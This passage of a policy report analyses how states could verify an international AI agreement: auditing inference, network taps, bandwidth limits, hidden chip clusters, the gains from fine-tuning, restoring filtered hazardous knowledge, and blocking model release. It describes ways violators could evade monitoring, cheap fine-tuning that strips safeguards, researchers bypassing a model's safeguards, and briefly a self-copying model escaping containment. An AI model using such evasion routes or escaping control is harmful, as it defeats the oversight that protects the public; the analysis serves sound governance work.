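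Random checks of a site's records would quickly reveal large-scale use of a prohibited model, but could take months to reveal small-scale use. If a violator with 100,000 declared H100s used the model to produce only as much as a sixteen-chip cluster could, that would be about 0.016% of the site's output. If all requests are about the same size, the verifier would need around 18,700 checks for a 95% chance of detecting this use, which would take two months at 300 checks a day. Random checks are still far better at finding a model in use than at finding a stored copy of its weights, because each day of use creates new records to check.

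False alarms accumulate in the same way. If one re-run in a thousand fails for technical reasons, 300 checks a day will produce a false alarm about every three days. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but if both sides got used to dismissing faults, a violator could pass off cheating as a fault. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

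The verifier must also check that the chips aren't doing secret work whose results never cross a monitored cable. It could use sensors to look for radio signals and other hidden ways of sending data out. It would try to make these channels too slow to be useful, since closing them completely is much harder. The verifier could also fill the memory of a group of chips with random data and then test samples of it, much as in the proofs of secure erasure. This would show that the memory had no room for another model, but would interrupt the chips' work for tens of minutes. Finally, the verifier could compare the declared work with the amount the chips should have been able to do.

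All of this assumes that the list of approved models contains no prohibited ones. A violator might get its prohibited model approved by giving a false account of how it was trained. Audits of answers would then show only that the violator was running the model it had declared, so inspectors would still need evidence about the training.

### What the checks need and when they could be ready

The possible methods differ in how much access they require. The first four in the table need at least some cooperation from the state being inspected.

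| Method | Access needed | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside the chips | Secure features in every chip, and data from the owner | Early versions are on sale, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps and audits | Inspectors on the site to install and guard the equipment | Many of the parts exist, but the full system is untested |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Sensors at the site and trusted computers to analyse the data | Technical problems remain, and small-scale use could hide in the margin of error |
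| Whistleblowers and interviews | Protected contact with staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | No consent needed | Already in use, with uncertain results |

Security features inside the chips would give the most detailed view. One of them, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions, and insecure chips might have to be replaced. They conclude that methods relying on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around technical methods until research advances.

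In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that a treaty would have to cover secret military and intelligence work. One scheme they describe needs simple verification devices in every data centre and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where computers can check confidential data without revealing them.

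Cankaya would keep even encrypted data inside the monitored site. He doubts that rival states could build chips that both would trust. In three decades of trying to build mutually trusted electronics, nuclear arms control researchers have managed only very simple devices. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore relies on its own computers and uses them to check the other's. The parts that both sides have to trust, such as the glass splitters that copy a signal from one optical fibre into two, are simple enough to inspect.

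Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the site, and taps on its internal connections about 0.2% to 1.5%. Neither figure includes the sealed room or the guards.

Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. The owner would prove that a particular model had produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) notes that existing proof systems take hundreds of seconds per request for models with billions of weights, and proposes a method based on sampling that needs less computation. Even the slow systems could be useful for random audits. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass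 of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, the chip could complete 300 proofs in less than three days, although frontier models are far larger.

The equipment has to be ready before a violation. Cankaya's goal is a system that inspectors could install in weeks or months from existing parts, but engineers still have to build and test it. If that work began only after a prohibited training run had finished, the violator might have years to use the model unobserved.

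### Why tools built for training stop helping

Some controls, such as limits on the flow of data between chips, lose their value once training ends. During training, all the chips adjust the same set of weights. With ordinary methods, each group of chips has to combine its adjustments with those of every other group after each step, and one full set of adjustments is about as large as the model. Afterward, each group can hold its own copy of the weights and work separately. The chips within a group still exchange a lot of data, but only text has to enter or leave the group.

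Running a model requires far less bandwidth than training one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running the hypothetical 1 TB model would write about 410 billion tokens a day. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 19 MB a second for the whole site, which a fast household internet connection could carry. At the same rate, sending the 1 TB of adjustments from a single training step would take 14.6 hours, and a training run with 10,000 steps would take almost 17 years. Inspectors could therefore set a bandwidth limit that made ordinary training impractical without slowing the use of a finished model.

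The limit may not work for long even against training, because newer methods let groups of chips exchange data less often. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

Monitors that only distinguish training from inference have a similar weakness, since they would classify running a prohibited model as permitted inference. Counting operations doesn't help much either. A training run above 10^24 FLOP breaks the MIRI draft's limit whatever the model can do, but the number of operations used to run a model doesn't show which model it is. *Beyond Training* also warns that inference thresholds, like training thresholds, would become outdated as software improves.

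Some training controls would still be useful. Shavit's snapshots of the weights in a chip's memory, for example, could reveal a model that wasn't on the approved list. In one respect inference is easier to audit than training, because inspectors can monitor a few hundred chips at a time. To audit a training run the same way, they might have to put the whole cluster inside one perimeter or tap its much faster internal connections.

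### Declared sites, rented chips and hidden clusters

How much computing power other states can deny a violator, and how quickly, depends on where its chips are. Suppose a violator has 100,000 chips in declared data centres at home, 20,000 rented from cloud companies abroad and 1,600 in hidden clusters.

The rented chips, 16% of the total, would probably be the quickest to cut off. Cloud companies have procedures for slowing, suspending or closing a customer's account, and they can restrict service by region. The technical step might take minutes once a company decided to act. Identifying the customer and getting a legal order could take much longer, particularly if the violator rented through other firms. *Beyond Training* relies on the companies' published procedures, which don't show how fast a company would act against a state's customers.

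Many of the commercial tools in that survey would also help little here, because companies built them to control access to models they host themselves. A violator would rent bare chips and load its own weights, so it could leave out the filters and token counts that come with a hosted model. The cloud company could still close the account, but it might not know it had a reason to. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments, who should notice violations sooner than an international verifier would, to report them. Failing to report one could be a sign of complicity.

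Running the model on foreign servers is also risky for the violator, because it would put a copy of its most valuable file in a building that another government could search. A cautious violator might instead rent foreign chips for ordinary work and free its own for the prohibited model. Cutting off the rented chips would reduce its total capacity, but it could drop the ordinary work and keep running the prohibited model. Foreign governments that sided with the violator might also refuse to cut it off.

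The declared data centres hold 82% of the chips. With the audit equipment already in place, other states could discover large-scale use of the prohibited model within days. If the violator disconnected the equipment, the hashes would stop arriving and those states would know almost at once, but the chips would keep running. Stopping them would take the violator's consent, outside pressure such as sanctions, an attack, or hardware that blocks unapproved work. Baker and colleagues include such hardware among the options, with the safeguard that several parties would have to approve any shutdown, but the hardware isn't ready to use.

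Monitoring would still force the violator to choose between running the prohibited model in its main data centres and appearing to comply. If it chose to appear compliant, it would lose most of its capacity to run the model, even if no one seized any chips. It could move some of the work to its hidden clusters, but in this example they are only 1.3% of the total.

Other states could do least about hidden clusters, because nobody has installed taps or sensors there. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to operations that use thousands of chips for months. They think that only two of their six methods, security features in the chips and network taps, might work against small-scale use. Inspectors can't tap a site they haven't found, so until someone finds it, only features that manufacturers had built into the chips before the violator hid them could stop those chips. If each chip needed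 a new licence every 90 days, for example, a hidden cluster could keep running for up to 90 days after other states stopped issuing licences. Chips without such a feature would run until they failed or somebody found them.

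## How much further training adds to a finished model

A hidden cluster that can run a prohibited model can also train it further. Limits on further training are worth enforcing only if the violator still has a lot to gain from it and would need more chips than it can hide. Measuring that gain and the chips it requires also helps to test the claim that a response must come before training ends. The end of training matters less as a deadline if the model improves gradually before it and keeps improving afterwards.

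### What an unfinished run is worth

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Suppose other states stop a frontier run after it has completed a share f of its planned operations. Frontier runs reached the same amount of computation

12 × ln(1/f) ÷ ln 5

months earlier. For a run stopped halfway, that is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.609, or 5.2 months. The table applies the formula to a 120-day run.

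| Day the run stops | Share completed | Age of a frontier run with the same computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 10% | 17 months |
| 30 | 25% | 10 months |
| 60 | 50% | 5 months |
| 90 | 75% | 2 months |
| 108 | 90% | 24 days |

Stopping the run on day 12 instead of day 60 would set the violator back an extra year. Stopping it on day 60 instead of day 108 would add only a little over four months. By this measure, the value of stopping a run falls fastest at the beginning and does not change abruptly on day 120.

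A half-trained model will probably do worse than an older model trained with the same amount of computation. The older model's developers could choose a size that suited their computing budget, whereas the violator's model is too large for the amount of text it has been trained on so far. It has also missed the end of pre-training, when many developers switch to better text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mix with more instructive and specialised text. This last phase, often called annealing, also resets the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

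The checkpoint has had no post-training either. Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but by only 6 points a year among models without reasoning training.

The violator could make up some of this shortfall. If a run planned for 10^26 operations were stopped halfway, a final phase one tenth as long as the completed part would take 5 × 10^24 operations. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 1,600 chips in one place could do this in about five weeks, but 16 chips would need about ten years. Interrupting a run therefore achieves much more if other states also prevent the violator from using large clusters.

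The formula can also overstate how much stopping a run achieves, because the violator's checkpoint benefits from newer methods than a five-month-old model did. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, stopping the run halfway sets the violator back only about three months. And if everyone else has obeyed the 10^24 limit, a 10^26 run stopped halfway has still used fifty times the limit, which it would have crossed on its second day.

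Under the draft, the agreement's technical body could ask for checkpoints of a declared run and order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. Testing the checkpoints would be better than estimating their ability from the number of operations, but the body would have no checkpoints to test from a secret run.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The best-known early figures come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1-Zero model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, starting from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 100,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market, or 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training. That implies about 2.7 million chip-hours for pre-training V3. If the chips worked equally efficiently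 in both stages, the reinforcement learning took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than the MIRI draft would allow.

Those figures are now out of date. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on its o3 model as on o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

They also studied how the gains grow with computation, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. The success rate R after an amount of computation C followed a curve that eventually flattens:

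R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is its ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The study's longest run used 100,000 chip-hours to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

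If B is 1, the violator gets half the possible gain from C_mid, two thirds from twice as much and 91% from ten times as much. A limit that takes effect after the violator has used ten times C_mid therefore denies it only 9% of the gain, compared with half if the limit stops it at C_mid. Timing matters here too, but the relevant date depends on how much post-training the violator has done rather than on when pre-training ended.

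The ceiling can also be raised. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues increased it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's last layer at higher precision. A violator that discovers a change like this gets a better model from the same chips. Limits on computation wouldn't prevent that improvement, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new methods or makes it use the ones it already has more reliably. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open-weight models, with 12 and 14 billion weights, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They measured how often each model solved a problem on the first try and how often it solved it at least once in 1,024 tries. Training most often raised the first rate and lowered the second, so the trained models were more consistent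 but solved fewer of the problems that the original models could occasionally solve.

There were exceptions. On a planning task that the larger model, Qwen3-14B, rarely solved, training raised its success rate on the first try from 3.8% to 9.9% and within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also classified the methods Qwen used on 240 questions. After training on mathematics, it used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that hadn't appeared in 16 answers from the original model. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original could never have used those methods. In the researchers' mathematical model, both gains and losses come from shifts among methods Qwen already had.

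If this is right, reinforcement learning partly substitutes for running a model many times. A violator with 100,000 chips has enough computing power to make a thousand attempts and keep the best, so it gains less from a model that succeeds more often on the first. A violator with sixteen chips can't make that many attempts, so raising the first-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% gives it about 2.6 times as many successes from the same hardware. Taking away a violator's chips therefore makes further training harder to carry out but also more valuable to it.

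### Improvements that need little or no training

Some ways of improving a finished model cost far less than retraining it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five types of technique: giving a model tools, writing better prompts, building software that guides it through a task (scaffolding), choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. They compared these by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. At the growth rate of frontier training, fivefold and twentyfold increases take about 12 and 22 months. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

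The review covered published results on particular tasks, without new experiments, so it doesn't justify multiplying the gains together. Developers have adopted many of these techniques since 2023, and a violator's model might already include them. But prompts, scaffolding and choosing among answers don't change the weights, so a limit on further training wouldn't cover them.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but needs so little computation that it may stay under a limit on training computation. *Beyond Training* lists fine-tuning a smaller existing model among four known ways to get around such limits. It also notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, leaving at most the hosting platform's controls, which don't apply to a violator with its own servers.

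### What sixteen hidden chips could train

The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored has sixteen H100s. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, that cluster reaches 10^22 operations in about seven days and 10^24 in about two years. The table shows the same calculation for other projects.

| Project | Amount of computation | Time on 16 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
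| The draft's threshold for monitoring | 10^22 operations | 7 days |
| The draft's limit on post-training | 10^23 operations | 10 weeks |
| Repeating R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 100,000 chip-hours | 260 days |
| Fine-tuning at 1% of a 10^26 run | 10^24 operations | 2 years |
| Reinforcement learning at 3.75% of a 10^26 run | 3.75 × 10^24 operations | 7 years |
| Doubling the pre-training of a 10^26 run | 10^26 operations | 198 years |

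These time estimates are optimistic for the violator, because training needs memory for more than the weights. Common methods store several extra numbers for each weight, so fully retraining a 1 TB model could take several terabytes of chip memory, while sixteen H100s have only 1.28 TB. The violator could avoid this problem by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues used LoRA in two of their four attempts to retrain each model.

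A state could also hide many clusters. A hundred of them would reach 10^24 operations in a week if they could work as a single cluster, but ordinary training requires faster connections than scattered buildings are likely to have. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts. Khatri and colleagues used some chips to generate attempts and others to adjust the weights, and got the best results when the chips generating attempts could use weights up to eight updates old.

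Their longest run took 7,400 updates. Suppose a violator ran that many updates on a 1 TB model and sent new weights to each hidden site after every eighth update. Over a 10-gigabit connection, all the transfers to one site would take about eight and a half days. Over a 100-megabit household connection, they would take more than two years. Fast private connections between the sites would make the project feasible, but intelligence services could look for them. With LoRA, the violator would need to send only the additional weights, which are far less data.

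Other states could block continued pre-training and reinforcement learning on the scale of a frontier developer, since both need thousands of chips for months, as the original run did. They probably couldn't block ordinary fine-tuning, the removal of safeguards or better scaffolding. They could stop a run of around 10^23 operations only if they found the hidden cluster within about ten weeks.

This fits the draft's aim of preventing only large modifications of existing models. But Scher and colleagues warn that a much more efficient fine-tuning method would pose a major risk to the agreement, and might come with little warning. If fine-tuning became a hundred times more efficient, sixteen chips could do in a week what now takes them two years.

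### Restoring knowledge that developers left out

Developers can make further training more necessary by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. A violator has no reason to do this to its own model, but an agreement could require it for permitted models. The experiments also show how much training it takes to teach a model something it never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues listed terms associated with hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the pre-training text. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to answer without seeing the options side by side, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

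The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the same subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the models had learned it. That is a large relative improvement, but all four attacks together took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attack would use close to ten chip-hours and cost about $50. The hidden cluster could complete such an attack in under an hour.

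O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The test questions and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material might take much more expertise. This could stop a small group, but a state has its own laboratories and specialists. Filtering also failed when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, because the models could use information they had never memorised. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

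Maiwald and colleagues repeated the exercise with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed virus proteins from the training data and later fine-tuned the models on those proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, needed between 1.4 × 10^19 and 2.4 × 10^19 operations to recover fully, which cost $47 to $79. Even the higher figure is about 1/400 of the level at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft, so this fine-tuning would fall below any practical limit on computation.

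A frontier model might be harder to restore than a smaller one, but the evidence conflicts. Maiwald and colleagues found that the training needed to restore a model rose with its size, both in total and as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of language models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering hurt larger models more. On medical text, the largest did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. Yet larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training. Maiwald's team gave every model the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which may explain part of the disagreement.

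The largest protein model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens of further training, about 0.4% of the 315 billion in its original training. If that share held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, recovery would take 4 × 10^23 operations, or more than nine months on sixteen chips. If the share keeps falling as models grow, recovery could take days. No published experiment comes close enough to that scale to show whether it does.

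### What small models cannot show

Results from small models may understate how much reinforcement learning would help a violator. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), notes that the larger model Khatri's team tested outperformed the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. A frontier model could be even more efficient.

Experiments on open models can also overstate the gains from further training. Many start from a model with little or no reasoning training, so the first improvements come easily. A frontier developer would probably have done months of reinforcement learning before calling its model finished, so its gains from more training would already have slowed. Outsiders wouldn't know by how much.

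Gains in mathematics don't reliably predict gains elsewhere. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, one model improved on many other tasks while the other got worse on them. The team also fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs to predict performance up to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning. One run kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of computation while the other began to level off, and the early results hadn't shown which run would level off. Weapons design and hacking differ more from these tests than programming does from mathematics, and computers can't check the answers for some of that work.

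An agreement might not produce better evidence of how much further training adds. The MIRI draft provides for tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, mainly to track progress in algorithms. If a violator trained a model with 10^26, inspectors would be using results from models trained with at most a hundredth of that computation to judge how much it could still improve. The best available comparison would be companies' records of the frontier models they trained before the agreement, including how much each stage of post-training had added.

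## What blocking public release still prevents

Taking away a violator's chips limits a prohibited model only while nobody else is running it. Once the violator releases the model, other people can use it, sometimes on their own chips. Other states can block some kinds of release from outside the violator's territory, though so far governments have tried this only on lawful models.

### Three ways to release a model

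A violator can publish the weights for anyone to download. It can also keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or an API. Or it can share the model with chosen allies by sending them the weights or giving them private access to its servers.

| Kind of release | Who could block it from outside | Can the violator or anyone else reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights | Websites that host model files, and cloud companies that run models for customers | No, once people have downloaded them |
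| Paid access | App stores, internet providers, payment companies, cloud companies, large customers | Yes, while the violator alone holds the weights |
| Sharing with allies | The allies' own governments, and states with influence over them | Yes for a connection, doubtful for weights |

Selling access abroad depends on foreign companies at almost every step. Apple and Google control which apps most phones can easily install, banks and card networks process the payments, and internet providers can block the violator's addresses. Some customers would get around the blocks by routing their traffic through another country, but few businesses would build a product that depends on doing so.

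Publishing depends much less on foreign companies. A popular hosting site would spread the files faster, but the violator can put them on a server in its own country and let downloaders pass on copies.

Diplomacy is the main way other states can try to stop a country from sharing the model's weights with its allies. An ally that depends on those other states for trade, chips or military protection may refuse the weights. If it accepts them, it could keep them even after the alliance ends.

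The MIRI draft would make a joint block easier to organise. Its first article forbids signatories from letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards superintelligence, and requires them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against states outside the agreement. This would make it hard for a signatory to justify letting its banks keep handling a violator's sales. But the violator would presumably deny that its model had anything to do with superintelligence.

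### How fast a government can switch off paid access

On 12 June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which it had released worldwide three days earlier. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that after the release, researchers at Amazon got the model to provide information on how to carry out a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control order then required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

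Anthropic turned off Fable and Mythos for all customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the order arrived. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, and customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

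A government can withdraw a hosted model within hours and restore it within weeks. The shutdown worked because Anthropic had kept the weights and was subject to American law. A state that shelters a violator would not issue such an order. Anthropic still had both models after the shutdown, and the order, as the company describes it, did not stop American employees from using them.

### What governments restricted in the DeepSeek case

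Governments can act against a foreign service only through its users and the companies between them and the service. Many governments did this after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek offered its models as an app, which sends users' questions to servers in China, and as weights that anyone could download. Malay Mail (2025) listed the first restrictions, and the United States added the broadest one a year later.

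| Government | What it restricted | What remained possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, January 2025 | The app | Running downloaded weights |
| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek products on government devices | Private use |
| India, February 2025 | Official use by finance ministry staff, whom it asked to avoid AI tools including ChatGPT | All other use |
| South Korea, February 2025 | New downloads of the app, and access from many government computers | Use by people who already had the app |
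| Germany, June 2025 | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores | Use of copies already on phones |
| United States, July 2026 | DeepSeek products, and services built on its models, at civilian agencies and their contractors | Private use |

None of these measures withdrew the weights. Fortune (2025) reported that after the app left South Korean app stores, people who already had it could keep using it, and the data protection agency could only advise them to be careful. According to DW, the suspension was to last only until the app complied with local law.

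App store blocks gave regulators some leverage, but a block puts pressure on a company only to the extent that the company wants the market. DeepSeek agreed to work with the Korean agency to strengthen its privacy protections before relaunching, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). In Italy, by contrast, Euronews (2025) reported that the company had told the regulator that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it.

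The American order covers 102 agencies. It bars them from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any they already have, including products that other companies built with DeepSeek's models (Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). It is unclear how much use the order ended. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) found no public sign that agencies had been running DeepSeek in operational systems. Several, including the Navy and the Department of Commerce, had already banned it.

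Products built by other companies are also hard to track (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). The Department of Homeland Security told agencies to monitor their network traffic for risks from DeepSeek, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). That could reveal an app that contacts DeepSeek's servers, but it would probably miss a copy of the weights on a contractor's own machines, which can run without contacting those servers.

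These governments were mostly worried about their own data. The American notice lists personal information reaching China and possible malware in the models. A ban on official use is a sensible remedy for that worry, since it applies to the people whose data are at risk. But a prohibited model would be most dangerous in the hands of people who wanted to misuse it, and they don't follow procurement rules. The DeepSeek bans are therefore decent evidence that states can keep a foreign model out of their own offices, but weak evidence that they could keep it from a determined criminal.

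### Publication as a second deadline

Before publication, other states have one holder to watch, bargain with and threaten. Afterwards they may have thousands, most of whom they can't identify. Suppose each holder has a 99% chance of keeping the weights private, independently of the others. The chance that nobody passes them on is then 37% with 100 holders and about 0.004% with 1,000.

Any measure to prevent publication has to be in place before the files go online, because there is almost no time to decide afterward. Anyone with a fast connection could download a 1 TB model in minutes, so a hosting site that removed it after an hour would be too late. South Korea acted against DeepSeek's app within weeks of R1's release. The American order came eighteen months after the release, and the government disclosed it only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI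 from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

A theft or leak has the same effect as a deliberate release, which is why Barnett treats covert copying by outsiders together with publication. Oddly, other states therefore benefit if the violator has good security, at least until they can get the weights under control.

American export rules have also distinguished between published and unpublished weights. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of certain unpublished weights but exempted published ones. In May 2025, the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Khawam argues that once weights are public, developers lose control of them and export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

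The most likely chokepoint is computing power. Most people who downloaded a 1 TB model couldn't afford the chips to run it at a useful speed, so they would have to rent some or pay a company to host it. If cloud companies refused, states and rich organisations could still use the model, but far fewer small groups could. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to use the cloud instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. That would also make a late block more effective, though each improvement in compression would make the block less effective.

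Governments can give cloud companies orders of this kind. On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a press release from the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP. However, a cloud company can refuse a named customer more easily than it can recognise a forbidden model. Anyone can fine-tune published weights and upload them under a new name, and a simple fingerprint of the file will then no longer match the original.

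Action against hosts would also meet resistance. An article in the legal magazine Lawfare describes talk in the United States of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes the Treasury Secretary saying sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put the Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign firms.

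That dispute is about lawful, widely used models, and a prohibited model would have fewer defenders. One writer in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea but still wants their developers to reduce risks to acceptable levels. A host could similarly accept a ban on one model because its risks are too high, while opposing a ban on all of a country's models.

If nobody restricts the hosts, publication could lead to more running copies than the violator's own data centres could support. By Epoch AI's higher estimate, 1% of the world's AI computing power would be about 160,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 100,000 in the violator's large cluster. Most of the public copies would do ordinary work, but their owners could remove any safeguards, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

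A model that could find computing power and copy itself would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that explored shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding.

The second deadline, publication of the model's weights, could come on the day training ends, or it may never come. The violator can also threaten to publish them if other states seize its chips. Responding states would then need to leave it something to lose by publishing. Sanctions they could still tighten would do this better than sanctions already at their maximum.

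### What a block costs a company and a state

Selling access to a model brings in money and users. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million tokens, the 410 billion tokens a day from the violator's large cluster would sell for about $6 million a day, or $2.2 billion a year. Losing most of that revenue could put a company out of business if it had borrowed money to train the model. A large state could cover the loss from its defence budget, and might prefer that nobody outside its ministries used the model.

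A block on sales can even increase internal use, because the violator keeps its chips and can use the ones that were serving customers to run copies for itself. If customers abroad had been using 60,000 of its 100,000 chips, a complete block would free them, and the violator could run two and a half times as many copies for its own purposes. Blocking sales makes more sense together with measures that take the chips away, or against a violator that can't afford to keep the chips running without the revenue.

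Blocking public release still prevents harm by customers. A developer that violated the prohibition might not watch carefully for misuse, and even a careful operator will miss some. The block also keeps foreign companies and hospitals from coming to depend on the model, a dependence that would make later sanctions harder to sustain.

### Whether a block drives the violator into secrecy

A violator that can't sell its model has less reason to admit that the model exists. Outsiders then lose a source of information, because anyone with an account can test a public service. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. Outsiders couldn't do that with a model kept inside a laboratory, and rivals couldn't learn from its answers either.

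This objection to blocking paid access is reasonable but weaker than it looks. Offering a prohibited model for sale comes close to admitting the violation, so a violator that fears punishment would probably hide the model even if every app store would accept it. The objection applies mainly to a developer that expects to be forgiven or can pass its model off as lawful.

The objection is much weaker when applied to published weights. Publication would tell other states almost everything they wanted to know about the model, but it would also give the files to criminals, armed groups and every other government. States that mainly want information can get it more safely by having selected outside testers use the model on the violator's servers. Limited access like this is practical. On 26 June, while the export controls on Anthropic's models were still in force, the American government let the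 company restore access to Mythos 5 for selected government organisations.

Countries outside the dispute may be a bigger problem than secrecy. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that when Washington restricts the best models, other states have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive partners. A violator could be such a partner. If its model were much better than the lawful ones, a country outside the agreement would give up a lot by helping to block its release, and the responding states would probably have to offer that country something in return.

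## What a state can gain from a hidden model it uses only internally

A state that can't sell its prohibited model abroad, or never meant to, can still run it inside its own laboratories and ministries. It benefits from whatever the model can do that lawful models can't, for as long as that difference lasts.

Some strategists think the gain could be enormous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and they set out two conditions for this to be true. First, the state's military ability would have to improve suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack the project before it produced an advantage. Second, the new ability would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Locating every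 missile submarine at once might meet the second condition, but better intelligence reports wouldn't. Barnett and Scher leave open how even an American national project could turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage.

There is better evidence for smaller gains, and the best of it concerns codebreaking.

### Codebreaking and cyber operations

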